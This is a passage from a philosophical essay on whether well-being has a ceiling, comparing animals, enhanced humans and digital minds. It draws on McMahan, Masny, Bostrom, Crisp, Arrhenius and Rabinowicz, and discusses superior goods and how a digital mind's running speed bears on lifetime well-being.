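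Faria raises a similar worry, noting that even humans vary a good deal in their sensitivity to pain, so it would be surprising if all species were alike. Greater cognitive complexity seems to have mixed effects on the intensity of feeling, which gives Višak some support, but greater emotional complexity seems to widen the range of intensity. Dung (2023), in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, likewise argues that if animals' well-being depends mainly on their conscious experiences, some species may be able to fare systematically better than others because they are capable of different experiences.

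Schukraft reports an earlier argument by Višak about fairness. Suppose a mouse can reach at most 10 on some scale and a human at most 100. A mouse now at 9 is doing about as well as a mouse can, while a human at 10 is doing badly. People who think benefits matter more the worse off someone is would have to help the mouse first, because 9 is less than 10. Višak concludes that theories implying such large differences in maximum well-being must be false. On the equality view, the mouse is at 0.9 and the human at 0.1, so the human comes first.

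Kagan agrees that the human should come first, but holds that the mouse really is worse off. On Kagan's view, a unit of well-being matters more morally when it belongs to a being of higher moral status. Višak's argument therefore shows that one of our assumptions must be wrong, but it doesn't show that the mistake is in how we compare well-being.

Višak's equality also holds only from moment to moment. Višak accepts that a longer life can contain more well-being, so a cat that fares as well as a human at every moment ends up with less over its whole life. A digital mind that ran for ten thousand years would have the same advantage over us. Faria points out an awkward consequence, already explored by Peter Vallentyne, that if short-lived animals are so much worse off, perhaps we should shift resources from most humans to most cats. Višak replies that this would do no good, since nobody can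 lengthen a cat's natural lifespan. Faria objects that radical enhancement might one day make that possible.

### The Superchimp

The remaining answer is that richer capacities allow greater flourishing. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, holds that a being's cognitive and emotional capacities limit how well it can fare, and that highly developed capacities give access to "forms and peaks" of well-being that other beings can't reach. A dog can't have deep personal relations, do creative work or attain the higher forms of knowledge, so its well-being is fairly low.

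But McMahan has to explain why nobody pities a contented dog. He distinguishes a being's *level of well-being* from its *fortune*, which is how that level compares with a standard appropriate to the being. A dog with a modest level of well-being can be fortunate, while an ordinary human adult at the same level would be very unfortunate. McMahan thinks that justice is concerned with fortune. If he is right, this answers Višak's argument about the mouse and the human without appealing to moral status. The mouse at 9 has less well-being but better fortune, so the human has the stronger claim to help.

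The distinction between fortune and well-being also explains why kind-relative flourishing seems to have a ceiling. Fortune has a ceiling if it is measured against the best that the being could achieve, because nothing can do better than its best. It doesn't follow that well-being has a ceiling, since a being with richer capacities can reach a higher level of it.

According to what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, we should judge how fortunate a being is by how well a member of its species with typical capacities could fare. McMahan's counterexample is the *Superchimp*, a chimpanzee to which genetic engineers give the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. The account implies that it is no more unfortunate than they are. McMahan thinks it is clearly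 more unfortunate, just as a child who had lost the same abilities would be.

McMahan then supposes that Superchimps can pass on their abilities and come to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The norm for the species rises, and McMahan finds it absurd that this would make the ordinary chimpanzees unfortunate when nothing in their lives has changed.

Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, defends species norms by allowing two kinds of deprivation. The brain-damaged Superchimp is deprived compared with what it could have been, but not compared with other chimpanzees. To address the rising norm, Grau imagines that genetic engineering has made humans far more intelligent, and that someone is then born with what we now call normal intelligence. It wouldn't be absurd to call this person deprived.

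Grau is probably right that people make both comparisons. But the person in Grau's example could have the same thoughts, pleasures and friendships as one of us. If cleverer neighbours arrived and this lowered the person's fortune without changing anything else, then fortune isn't the same as how well the life goes, and an upper bound on fortune limits only how the person compares with others.

McMahan also doubts that a being's kind settles what counts as flourishing for it. When an individual's nature differs greatly from that of its kind, its own nature counts instead. McMahan prefers to measure flourishing against the highest capacities that the individual has achieved or natively had the potential to achieve, but admits that this standard has an uncomfortable result. Suppose that two infants will never develop beyond their present state, one because of brain damage and the other because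 of a condition present from conception. On this standard, only the first has suffered a misfortune.

### Unused potential

McMahan separates fortune from well-being, but Masny (2022), in *Wasted Potential*, thinks that both affect how good a life is for its subject. Sophie Germain, an early nineteenth-century French mathematician, had close relationships, refined pleasures and important achievements, but she lived in a society that kept women out of the École Polytechnique and regularly ignored her work. Masny finds her life both very good and tragic, and argues that a life is worse for its subject the further it falls short of the subject's potential.

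Masny defines an individual's potential as the highest level of well-being they could have reached without a significant change to their constitution. Masny rejects the species maximum as the standard, because by that standard everyone who won fewer championships than the basketball player Michael Jordan would have a tragic life.

One reason to take potential into account comes from comparing humans with other animals. Suppose that a life is worth living only if its well-being reaches a certain level, which is the same for every species. If that level is low enough for a mouse's life to be worth living, a human who lived a mouse-like life would also have a life worth living, which Masny finds hard to accept. If the level is higher, hardly any animal has a life worth living.

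Separate boundaries for humans and animals don't work either. If the boundary were 0 for humans and −10 for animals, egalitarians would have a reason to take well-being from a woman at −1, whose life isn't worth living, and give it to a dog at −9, whose life is. Masny avoids these problems by keeping one boundary and deducting points for unused potential, so the mouse loses almost nothing while the human in the mouse-like life loses a lot.

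This has surprising consequences for minds with enormous potential. One formula that Masny mentions, though it isn't the one Masny prefers, is

goodness of a life = (well-being)² / potential

A human at 60 with a potential of 100 has a life worth 36. A digital mind with a well-being of 1,000 and a potential of 100,000 has a life worth only 10. Masny prefers to subtract something for unused potential instead. If the deduction were a tenth of the shortfall, the human would score 56 and the digital mind −8,900, so the digital mind's life would not be worth living even though it has nearly seventeen times the human's well-being.

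The engineer could have made the digital mind's life better by giving it less potential from the start. If its potential had been 1,000, its life would have been worth 1,000 on either version. Masny accepts this kind of implication. On this view, taking away someone's musical gifts after birth doesn't help them, since it only stops them from using a potential they had, but it is better to be born without gifts one would never use. In support, Masny suggests that Jordan would be glad to learn that he couldn't have won a seventh title. Perhaps he would, but that might be because he would lose a regret, and the digital mind needn't regret anything.

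Even if Masny is right, unused potential puts no upper limit on well-being. A digital mind that realised its full potential of 100,000 would have no unused potential to count against it, so its life would be worth 100,000. Well-being would have a limit if only the share of potential realised counted, but Masny explicitly rejects this. That view implies that a fortunate mouse would have as good a life as a fortunate human, and that we might have to help someone who was already much better off than others merely because they had realised slightly less of their potential.

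### A device that presses a button

Mice may be too easy a test of the equality view, because they are familiar and people can sympathise with them. A harder test would be a device whose whole nature is to press one button, and which presses it perfectly. By Dorsey's general formula, the good for a button-presser is to flourish as a button-presser, and this device could not flourish more.

The obvious reply is that nothing is good or bad for a device like this. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* distinguishes what makes a subject better or worse off from what makes something a subject at all, and defends the view that all and only conscious beings are subjects. Perfectionism is a theory only of what makes a subject better off. A perfectionist can add that a being must be conscious to be a subject, which excludes both the ordinary button-presser and well-watered plants.

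Now suppose that an engineer gives the device a flicker of feeling. It feels very faintly content at each press, and it can't feel or do anything else. It is now a subject and still a perfect specimen. Here it is beside a mouse, a human and a digital mind with vast capacities that it mostly fails to use, on an imaginary common scale:

| Subject | Level | Highest level possible for it | Share of the highest level |
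|---|---|---|---|
| Button-presser | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mouse | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Human | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Digital mind | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

If richer capacities allow greater flourishing, well-being depends on the level of flourishing reached, so the digital mind is best off and the button-presser worst. If each kind's full flourishing counts equally, well-being depends on the share of that full flourishing reached, and the order is reversed. If each kind has its own separate scale, the lives cannot be ranked against each other.

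A ranking that puts the button-presser first is very hard to believe. The share column rescales kinds the way zero-one normalisation rescales preferences, so the same objection about thermostats applies. Višak could answer that the argument from evolution covers only animals, whose capacities for pleasure have a common function. That would exclude the button-presser, but it would also exclude every other engineered mind, so the equality view would no longer limit how well a digital mind could fare. If equality instead follows from the idea of fulfilling one's own nature, it applies to engineered minds, including the button-presser.

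The equality view would also make well-being very easy to produce. Višak discusses the related objection that if a happy insect can be as well off as a happy human, perhaps we should welcome climate change for the vast numbers of insects it might bring. Višak replies by appealing to the view that existing and not existing can't be compared for the being in question, so we have no reason to create insects just because they would be well off. Faria adds that most insects die young and painfully, so more of them would probably mean more misery.

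Faria's point wouldn't apply to button-pressers, because an engineer could build them to last and never suffer. If Višak's reply is right, nobody would have a reason to create them. But once a billion of them existed, each would be as well off as the best-off human and would lose as much if the power failed. They would also be super-beneficiaries, since each would need hardly any resources. So capping each mind's well-being at the level of a flourishing human would make it easier for many simple minds to have more well-being in total than that human.

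### The kind and purpose of a digital mind

A perfectionist has to decide what kind of thing a digital mind is before saying how well it could fare. It might be a computer program, a model of a certain design, a reasoner, a valuer or the only one of its kind.

Statistical norms are particularly unsuited to software. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a mind that is doing well by the standard of its kind, then adds a million copies of a much more capable version. If the statistical norm for the kind decides who is flourishing, the thousand older minds go from good fortune to misfortune in an afternoon. Deleting the new version would restore their good fortune. In McMahan's story of the multiplying Superchimps, the same kind of change takes many generations.

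Schukraft's definition of capacity for welfare has a similar limitation. How well a pig can fare depends on which possibilities we include. If we consider only lives spent in a factory-farm crate, a crated pig can't fare well, and we ignore that the crate is what makes its life a tragedy. If we include re-engineering its brain, the pig might feel pleasures far beyond those of any creature that has ever lived, but that doesn't help us decide how to treat ordinary pigs. Schukraft therefore includes only the normal variation within a species. That makes sense for animal charities, but it excludes the engineered cases that matter most here. What counts as normal can also change, since if farmers bred the re-engineered pigs by the million, their pleasures would be normal for the new breed.

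A designer's intention doesn't seem to settle what is good for the thing designed. Aristotelians tie a being's good to its *telos*, the end or purpose that belongs to its nature, and people do determine the purposes of what they make. A knife is for cutting because its maker meant it to be, but cutting well makes it a good knife without doing the knife any good. If a couple have a child so that someone will take over the farm, the child's good doesn't consist in farming. Likewise, if an engineer builds a digital mind to sort mail and it turns out to be curious, affectionate and devoted to music, its good doesn't seem to consist in sorting mail.

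Makers' intentions also seem to be the wrong sort of fact to determine whether a mind is flourishing. Suppose two engineers independently write the same program, one as a mail sorter and the other as a companion, and the two minds have the same thoughts and feelings. It is hard to believe that one is flourishing and the other failing because their makers had different intentions. A mind that came about by accident would have no purpose on this view, yet it could surely be happy or miserable.

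Kauppinen's formal aims avoid these problems because they depend on a being's capacities, not its origins. A designer can then affect a mind's telos only by affecting its capacities. A mind that can reason does better or worse by the standards of reason, whatever its designer wanted it for. A mind that could only press a button could have only a button-presser's good, but that would be because of how it works.

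Shulman and Bostrom admit that radically superhuman flourishing is less clear on such an account than superhuman pleasure or preference satisfaction. They are right to hesitate if each kind has its own scale, or if full flourishing counts the same for every kind. But the first view sets no upper bound on well-being, and the second implies that the button-presser is as well off as the people with the best lives.

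The more defensible versions of perfectionism leave more room for improvement. If all reasoners or valuers belong to a single kind, the same standard would apply to humans and many digital minds, and humans fall far short of it where it requires a deep understanding of the world. Masny similarly judges that humans fall far short of their potential in general. We can get an idea of that potential by imagining a whole life like its best moments, and very few lives come near this. Animals get much closer to their own maximum because they have fewer capacities to perfect. Perfectionism may therefore imply that a mouse with a good mouse life could hardly do better, while humans and any other minds of our kind could do much better.

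## Whether greater capacities open up greater goods

Suppose that a single scale of well-being covers every mind, so that different kinds of minds can be compared. Minds that are much better off than humans might have more of the goods found in human lives, or they might have goods that no human can have. If there are goods of the second sort, a limit on knowledge, friendship and the other familiar goods caps well-being only in lives that contain no other goods.

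### Bostrom's argument from the human range

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that greater capacities could make lives much better. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond what any present human could attain without new technology. He lists three general central capacities. *Healthspan* is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. *Cognition* covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour. *Emotion* is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. A digital mind could be posthuman in this sense without ever having been human.

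Bostrom starts with gains that people already want, such as a longer life. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said it would be worth watching their diet, exercising and avoiding alcohol and stress to get there. Bostrom suspects that people use the first question to show that they have come to terms with death. He gives more weight to the answers of the very old, who know what is at stake. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

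For cognition, Bostrom observes that talented people seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a gifted musician doesn't seem to care less than a mediocre one about getting better. Some of this eagerness comes from fame and money, but he guesses that it would survive without them, even among people in solitary confinement with nothing but books and instruments. He then argues that if every gain within the human range is worth having, it would be implausible for further gains to lose their value just beyond it.

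Emotion is the hardest case, because people disagree about what makes one emotional character better than another. Bostrom allows that emotional excellence might have a maximum and that the best people might already be close to it. He doubts this because human brains may be unable to produce some valuable emotions. A young child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and adults may be just as unable to understand the value of posthuman feelings.

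The argument makes it unlikely that well-being stops rising exactly where human ability ends, but it has less force against a limit that lives could approach but never reach. If each step up in musical ability added half as much to a life as the step before, every musician would have a reason to want the next one, yet all the steps beyond the human range would together add no more than the last step within it. Bostrom says in a footnote that it is hard to tell whether the gains are constant, shrinking or growing, though he later writes that for many faculties they appear to grow. The eagerness of talented people is too rough a measure to settle the question because, as he also notes, some of them may have become talented because they were unusually eager to begin with.

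He adds an argument from ignorance. A posthuman could have more thoughts, feelings and courses of life than a human could, so it would be surprising if the small human region contained all the best ones. He compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its valley. A sage who climbed the ridge and saw plains, forests and a sea could reasonably expect such a vast country to contain something valuable. This is a good reply to someone who has never considered other ways of living, but it doesn't remove a ceiling that follows from what well-being is. On the share view of desires, for example, no life in the larger space would be above 1, because no one can have more than all of their desires satisfied.

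### Interest, purpose and fulfilment in *Deep Utopia*

In 2008, Bostrom wrote that a mind with enough cognitive capacity could find "virtually inexhaustible" sources of meaning. He is more hesitant in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which considers what would be left for people to do in a world whose practical problems had been solved. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which human effort has no practical use at all. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit new skills into their brains, so no one would need to train or study.

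This threatens some goods and makes others easier to get. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and in such a world human effort would produce none. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for meaning. AI could also design challenges that stretch people's abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose", and intense experiences of beauty might make up for any meaning still missing. According to Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), much of Bostrom's book describes how other people could supply purpose. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* gives the example of a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you, personally, to do something, so that even a machine that could do it better would be no substitute.

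Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh rich experience against lost meaning. The answer depends on how goods combine. Enough rich experience can make up for lost meaning if well-being is the sum of the two goods, but not if well-being is only as high as the lower one.

Bostrom also considers whether very long lives and enormous populations would use up everything interesting, with later discoveries mattering less and less. A reviewer on steve.blog (2024) thinks there is no upper bound to ideas, because each one recombines earlier ones and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Twenty ideas can be combined in more than a million ways, but most of those combinations may be as dull as the position of a grain of sand. The question is then the earlier one of whether the kinds of truth worth knowing could run out. Bostrom leaves it open, and one review excerpted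 in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* lists "Can fulfillment get full?" among the questions on which he surveys the possible answers without choosing one.

The Arena reviewer complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in a solved world. If the reviewer is right, any limit Bostrom finds may come from human tastes and human ways of needing a purpose, which an engineered mind might not share.

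### What enhancement would cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that people should reject such capacities. According to Penguin Random House's description of his book *Humanity's End*, he criticises four advocates of radical enhancement, including Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey. Agar holds that the value of an experience is relative to a species, so experiences that humans rightly treasure may be worthless to posthumans, and vice versa. He therefore thinks radical enhancement would cut people off from experiences they have good reason to value, from those they love and even from themselves.

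Suppose a woman plays cards every Friday with three old friends. After radical enhancement, she can work out everyone's hand within a few tricks and knows what each friend is about to say. Bostrom would reply that greater abilities needn't spoil simple pleasures, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. That may be true of songs, but it is less convincing for the card game, which was enjoyable partly because the four friends found it about equally hard. Bostrom can add that she could find new friends and harder games, but she had reason to care about these friends.

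Agar's critics say his argument is circular, because being human is no more a reason to stay human than being a child is a reason to stay a child. It is also unclear where humanity ends, since a person could acquire implants and altered genes one at a time. These are fair objections to a general duty to remain human, but they are weaker against the woman's particular reason to keep her Fridays.

Agar's argument concerns what humans have reason to become. Even if the woman is right to refuse, a digital mind that never had human friends to lose could be far better off than she is.

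The same is true of the worry that nobody would survive such a change to enjoy its benefits. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Turning into Haydn wouldn't benefit Bloggs if he lost his memories, goals and personality in the process. Bostrom answers that enhancement could preserve these things, particularly if it happened gradually, added to old abilities without replacing them, and left people free to choose each step. He also points out that adults differ enormously from the infants they once were, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for an infant. The comparison helps, but it is imperfect because an infant has no projects or settled character to lose. If Bostrom is wrong, Bloggs can't have a posthuman's good life, but that doesn't make the life any less good for the posthuman.

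### The competent judges

A natural way to find out whether posthuman goods are better than ours would be to ask someone who had tried both. John Stuart Mill proposed this test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1863), and Bostrom's appeal to the old and the talented relies on the same idea. According to Mill, if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, that one is more valuable. If they would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", it is superior in quality, and the quantity of the other pleasure hardly matters.

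Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, interprets the preference of Mill's judges as fallible evidence that a pleasure is better, not as what makes it better. The judges must have enjoyed both pleasures in the right way. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer is not qualified to judge the pleasures of philosophy.

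No human has had a posthuman good, so no human is competent to rank such goods against ours. Mill thought humans could judge between their own lives and a pig's because they know both sides. Crisp concedes that nobody has lived a pig's whole life, but humans eat, drink, sleep and play as pigs do, so they have some idea of what it is like. A posthuman might similarly know enough about human life to compare it with its own.

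Even a posthuman's verdict would be hard to trust. A digital mind built from scratch would never have enjoyed a human life. An enhanced human would remember one, but if Agar is right, she might no longer be able to enjoy what she used to. She would then resemble the philosopher Alan Ryan's "half-hearted sensualist", who can't estimate the attractions of debauchery. An engineer could also build in a strong preference for posthuman pleasures, and the resulting testimony would be no better evidence of their value than an addict's devotion is of a drug's. So we can't currently use such verdicts to tell whether posthuman goods are better than ours.

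### Haydn and the oyster

Comparisons between human goods and simpler ones are easier. In a thought experiment of Crisp's, an oyster's faint pleasures eventually add up to more than a human life. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will be cheerful, popular and successful, and will die at 77. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. Nobody wants the oyster's life, so the angel offers to make it as long as you like.

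The oyster never gets bored, so basking stays as pleasant as it was at first. If each of Haydn's 77 years is worth ten thousand of the oyster's, the oyster's total well-being exceeds his after 770,000 years. Some people accept this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, but many would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster's lasted. Crisp thinks Mill can justify that choice, because on Mill's view the pleasure Haydn took in conducting the *Oxford* Symphony at his own degree ceremony could be worth more than any amount of oyster pleasure.

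Crisp stresses that "higher" is relative. He would prefer the taste of a good cappuccino to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, and wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino. If goods can be ranked in this way, there might be a good that is higher than philosophy in the same way that philosophy is higher than cappuccino.

Other philosophers have applied the same idea to whole lives. In his 1986 essay, Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity whose only good things are Muzak and potatoes. He claimed the century would be better, even though every day of the eternity would be worth living. James Griffin held that fifty years with satisfying relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment are better than any number of years barely worth living.

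### Superior goods

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's *Value Superiority* (2015) makes these claims precise. One good is *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other, and *weakly superior* if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. Haydn's moment on the podium is an example of strong superiority, and Griffin's fifty years of weak superiority, since Griffin doesn't claim that a single day at the high level would be enough.

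If some posthuman good is superior to a familiar one in either sense, the value of the familiar good must level off. Karsten Klint Jensen proved this for any scale that assigns ordinary numbers to both. Every amount of the familiar good has to receive a lower number than some particular amount of the superior one, so its value can't increase without limit. Changing the scale doesn't avoid the problem, because that amount of the superior good still ranks above every amount of the familiar one. So showing that knowledge or friendship levels off doesn't show that well-being has a ceiling, since we should expect the same if there were a superior good. Levelling off isn't evidence of a superior good either, since a good can level off with nothing above it.

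Superiority also doesn't require a vast difference in value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe three goods, A, B and C, whose first units are worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further unit of a good is worth half as much as the one before.

| Good | One unit | Two units | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of A is worth more than any amount of C, so A is strongly superior to C. If C were the best music humans can appreciate and A were posthuman music, one posthuman piece would be better than any amount of human music. Yet that piece would be worth only a quarter more than the most that human music could provide, and an endless supply of posthuman music only two and a half times as much.

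If there were further goods above A, whether well-being had a ceiling would depend on how their limits grew. With limits of 4, 6, 10, 16 and so on without end, well-being would have no ceiling even though every good would saturate. With limits of 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, all of them would stay below 8, and if a life could draw on only one level at a time, 8 would be a ceiling on well-being. One can therefore believe in superior goods without believing that digital minds could fare vastly better than humans.

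Crisp reads Mill as holding the more radical view that higher and lower pleasures have no common unit. On this view, a posthuman with a higher good would be better off than any human without it, and digital minds could still fare better than humans. But calling them "a thousand times better off" would be meaningless, and so would the measure of headroom.

### Getting there by small steps

The standard objection to superiority uses a series of small changes. Bostrom imagines posthuman music that "is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". If we removed one barely noticeable layer of structure at a time from a piece of this music, we would eventually be left with Muzak. If the first piece outranks any amount of Muzak, then some piece in the series must, it seems, outrank any amount of the next, although the two are almost the same. Jesper Ryberg concluded that there are no such superiorities.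 Crisp raises the same puzzle about Mill, since it is hard to see why a tiny change should make an infinitely large difference.

Goods A, B and C show that one good can be strongly superior to another even when no step between them involves strong superiority. A is strongly superior to C, but A is not strongly superior to B, because enough of B is worth nearly 6, and B is not strongly superior to C, because enough of C is worth nearly 4. Ryberg's argument assumes that a superior good must be infinitely better, which would follow if the values of separate units added up.

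Weak superiority is harder to avoid. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a series is weakly superior to the last, then at least one good must be weakly superior to its immediate neighbour. The proof assumes only that we can rank all the goods consistently. In the example this happens at both steps, since two units of A are better than any amount of B, and two units of B are better than any amount of C. We can either give up superiority or accept that a slightly better good can be weakly superior, which is easier to believe once we see that the difference in value may be small. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that the right response may vary. The second response seems wrong for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, because enough of the fainter pleasure ought to make up for the difference. But they think it may be unproblematic on an objective-list theory with perfectionist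 elements.

Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, clarifies a drawback of that response. Weak Independence is the principle that if one good is at least as good as another, then replacing the other with it never makes a collection worse. Crisp's own preferences illustrate the problem. He would choose all of Jane Austen over any amount of mild massage, but he would happily give up *Northanger Abbey* for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure, as long as he kept the other novels.

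Suppose the six novels are equally good, and someone thinks all six together outrank any amount of lower pleasure, but that a certain heap of it is worth more than the sixth novel. By Weak Independence, the heap alone must then be at least as good as one novel alone. If we replace the novels with such heaps one by one, six heaps are at least as good as six novels, which contradicts the claim that the novels outrank any amount. Cato's proof has the same structure. Anyone who accepts Weak Independence must therefore accept either strong superiority or no superiority at all, and strong superiority implies an abrupt break between two neighbours in the series.

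Theorists who think that goods saturate have already rejected Weak Independence. Suppose that someone knows ten truths about a pond and one about a star. An eleventh truth about the pond might be slightly better than the truth about the star if each were all the person knew, but replacing the truth about the star with it would leave the person worse off. So an objective-list theorist who accepts saturation can believe in superior goods without giving up any further principle. A desire theorist who simply adds up satisfactions can't, because on the balance view enough small satisfactions always outweigh a larger one, unless the larger one is infinitely strong.

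### Whether the list is already complete

Someone who accepts all this can still deny that any goods are higher than the human ones. On this view, Haydn's life outranks the oyster's because it contains knowledge, friendship, achievement and beauty, which the oyster's lacks. A posthuman would have no such advantage over Haydn. Its new art would still be something to appreciate aesthetically, its new emotions would be forms of love or joy, and its science would be knowledge. It would have more or better examples of goods that Haydn already had, and the contribution of those goods to well-being may level off.

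This reply is serious because nobody has proposed a convincing good that falls outside the usual headings, and Bostrom's unknown emotions are by definition ones that nobody can describe. But it is easy to make a list complete by using broad headings. The taste of coffee and the pleasure of philosophy both fall under pleasure, yet if Crisp is right, one outranks any amount of the other. Superior goods could therefore appear under existing headings. We could then know the limit of aesthetic appreciation in a human life without knowing the limit for a mind that can follow far more complex music.

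We should also expect any list of goods to look complete to the beings who wrote it. A creature capable of pleasure and companionship but not of science would list two goods and notice nothing missing. Adults can tell a child that its list is too short because they have been children and know what came later. Nobody can do the same for us, so our not knowing of a higher good is weak evidence that there is none. But the creature's ignorance wouldn't be evidence for any particular good missing from its list. The best support for superior goods is that greater capacities seem to have opened up goods that many people wouldn't trade for any amount of the simpler ones. That pattern is based on a few comparisons between very simple minds and our own, all made by humans.

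## Ceilings at a moment and totals over a life

A limit on how well off anyone can be at a moment doesn't limit how many good moments a life contains. A mind with no goods beyond the human ones could therefore still have a far better life than any human if it had more time to enjoy them. The Stoics and Epicurus denied that happiness grows by lasting longer, but few people would now agree that thirty happy years are as good for someone as eighty.

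### Adding up the moments

Philosophers often picture a life as a graph of momentary well-being against age. On the *additive view*, lifetime well-being is the area under the curve. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble names the hedonists Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley as its leading defenders, but the view doesn't require hedonism. Momentary well-being could also consist of satisfied desires, or of a mixture of knowledge, friendship and pleasure.

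Suppose that nobody can get more than 10 units of well-being in a subjective year, and that a flourishing human gets 7 a year for 80 years. A digital mind that runs a thousand times faster lives through 80,000 subjective years in the same time.

| Life | Subjective years | Units per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 7 | 560 |
| Human at the cap | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Fast digital mind | 80,000 | 7 | 560,000 |
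| Fast digital mind at the cap | 80,000 | 10 | 800,000 |

Speed multiplies the digital mind's total well-being by 1,000, and raising the mind to the cap multiplies that total by only a further 1.4 or so. On the additive view, a ceiling just above the human level therefore makes little difference to how good a digital mind's life could be.

The figures assume that a year at 0 adds nothing to a life. If a year had to reach 6 before it added anything, the human would have a total of 80 and the fast mind 80,000, and raising the fast mind to the cap would multiply its total by 4. Speed would still multiply the total by 1,000, except under antifrustrationism, where extra years at the ceiling of zero add nothing.

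One could also measure how good a life is by averaging its moments instead of adding them up. Atomists hold that how well someone fares at a time depends only on that time, and that the order of the times makes no difference to the whole. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* explains that this view allows averaging. If the average decides, the human and the fast mind at 7 have equally good lives, and no life can go above 10. But adding a year at 6 to a life that averaged 7 would make it worse, and a child who lived for only one perfect day would have had the best life possible. These results are bad enough to rule out a pure average.

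Anyone who adds up well-being over moments also has to decide which goods count again each year. Suppose that knowing everything worth knowing contributes 4 units. If knowledge counts again each year, 80,000 years of it contribute 320,000 units. If each truth counts only once in a life, the contribution is 4 units however long the life. The levelling-off of knowledge therefore limits its contribution to a whole life only if each truth counts once.

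Desire theorists often count duration. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that Dorsey gives more weight to desires that people hold for longer, and that Heathwood counts how long a desire and its satisfaction overlap. The mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist would then gain well-being every year from its single desire. The share view puts it at the maximum of 1 at every moment, but the sum over those moments has no upper limit.

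### How fast a digital mind could run

Computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, millions of times the rate at which neurons fire, and signals can travel faster in electronics than in nerves. Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. At a million times human speed, a subjective year would last about 32 seconds.

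A brain does an enormous number of things at once, and a chip may need many cycles to reproduce one of them, so a very fast mind would need a lot of hardware working in parallel as well as fast chips. Shulman and Bostrom assume the hardware is available. They expect running a mind twice as fast to cost roughly twice as much, until the speed approaches the limits of the technology and each further gain costs more.

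If costs rise in this way, running a mind faster doesn't make well-being cheaper. The hardware that runs one mind at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand minds at human speed for the same number of subjective years. But speed puts all of those years into one life. A rich man who doubles his spending on doctors may gain a few months, while a digital mind that rents twice as much hardware could live through twice as many subjective years in the same calendar time.

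### Clock time and felt time

A fast mind gains nothing from its extra subjective years if well-being accumulates with clock time. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life, and Bostrom (2006) proposed in *Desire, time and ethical weight* that the duration of desires also be measured in subjective time.

Mogensen argues against this view, at least for pleasures and pains. He begins with the thought experiment that persuades many people to accept it. Tiny probes record all of a woman's neural activity from birth to death. Programmers then use the recordings to simulate the whole life of this woman, Simone, sometimes over decades and sometimes in less than an hour. If the simulations are conscious, they all have the same experiences in the same order. None of them could tell from those experiences how fast it was running, so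 it seems that the fast Simone can't have a worse life than the slow one.

To answer this, Mogensen asks what it is for time to *feel* long. Believing that it was long isn't enough, since someone who was in pain for six minutes and always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake.

On one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up compared with the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen thinks that if felt duration is only a difference in speed between our thoughts and outside events, it doesn't matter in itself. A toothache is no worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are racing.

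Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an event feel longer. People see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, sees flicker up to about 146, so it may have more frames per second. Rethink Priorities estimates a roughly 70% chance that species differ in morally relevant ways in how they experience time. It reasons that a faster rate of experience creates more moments of pain or pleasure in the same event.

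Mogensen replies that a mind could be conscious continuously, with no frames to count. If we counted each unbroken stretch of consciousness as one experience, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse for such a mind than one second of pain.

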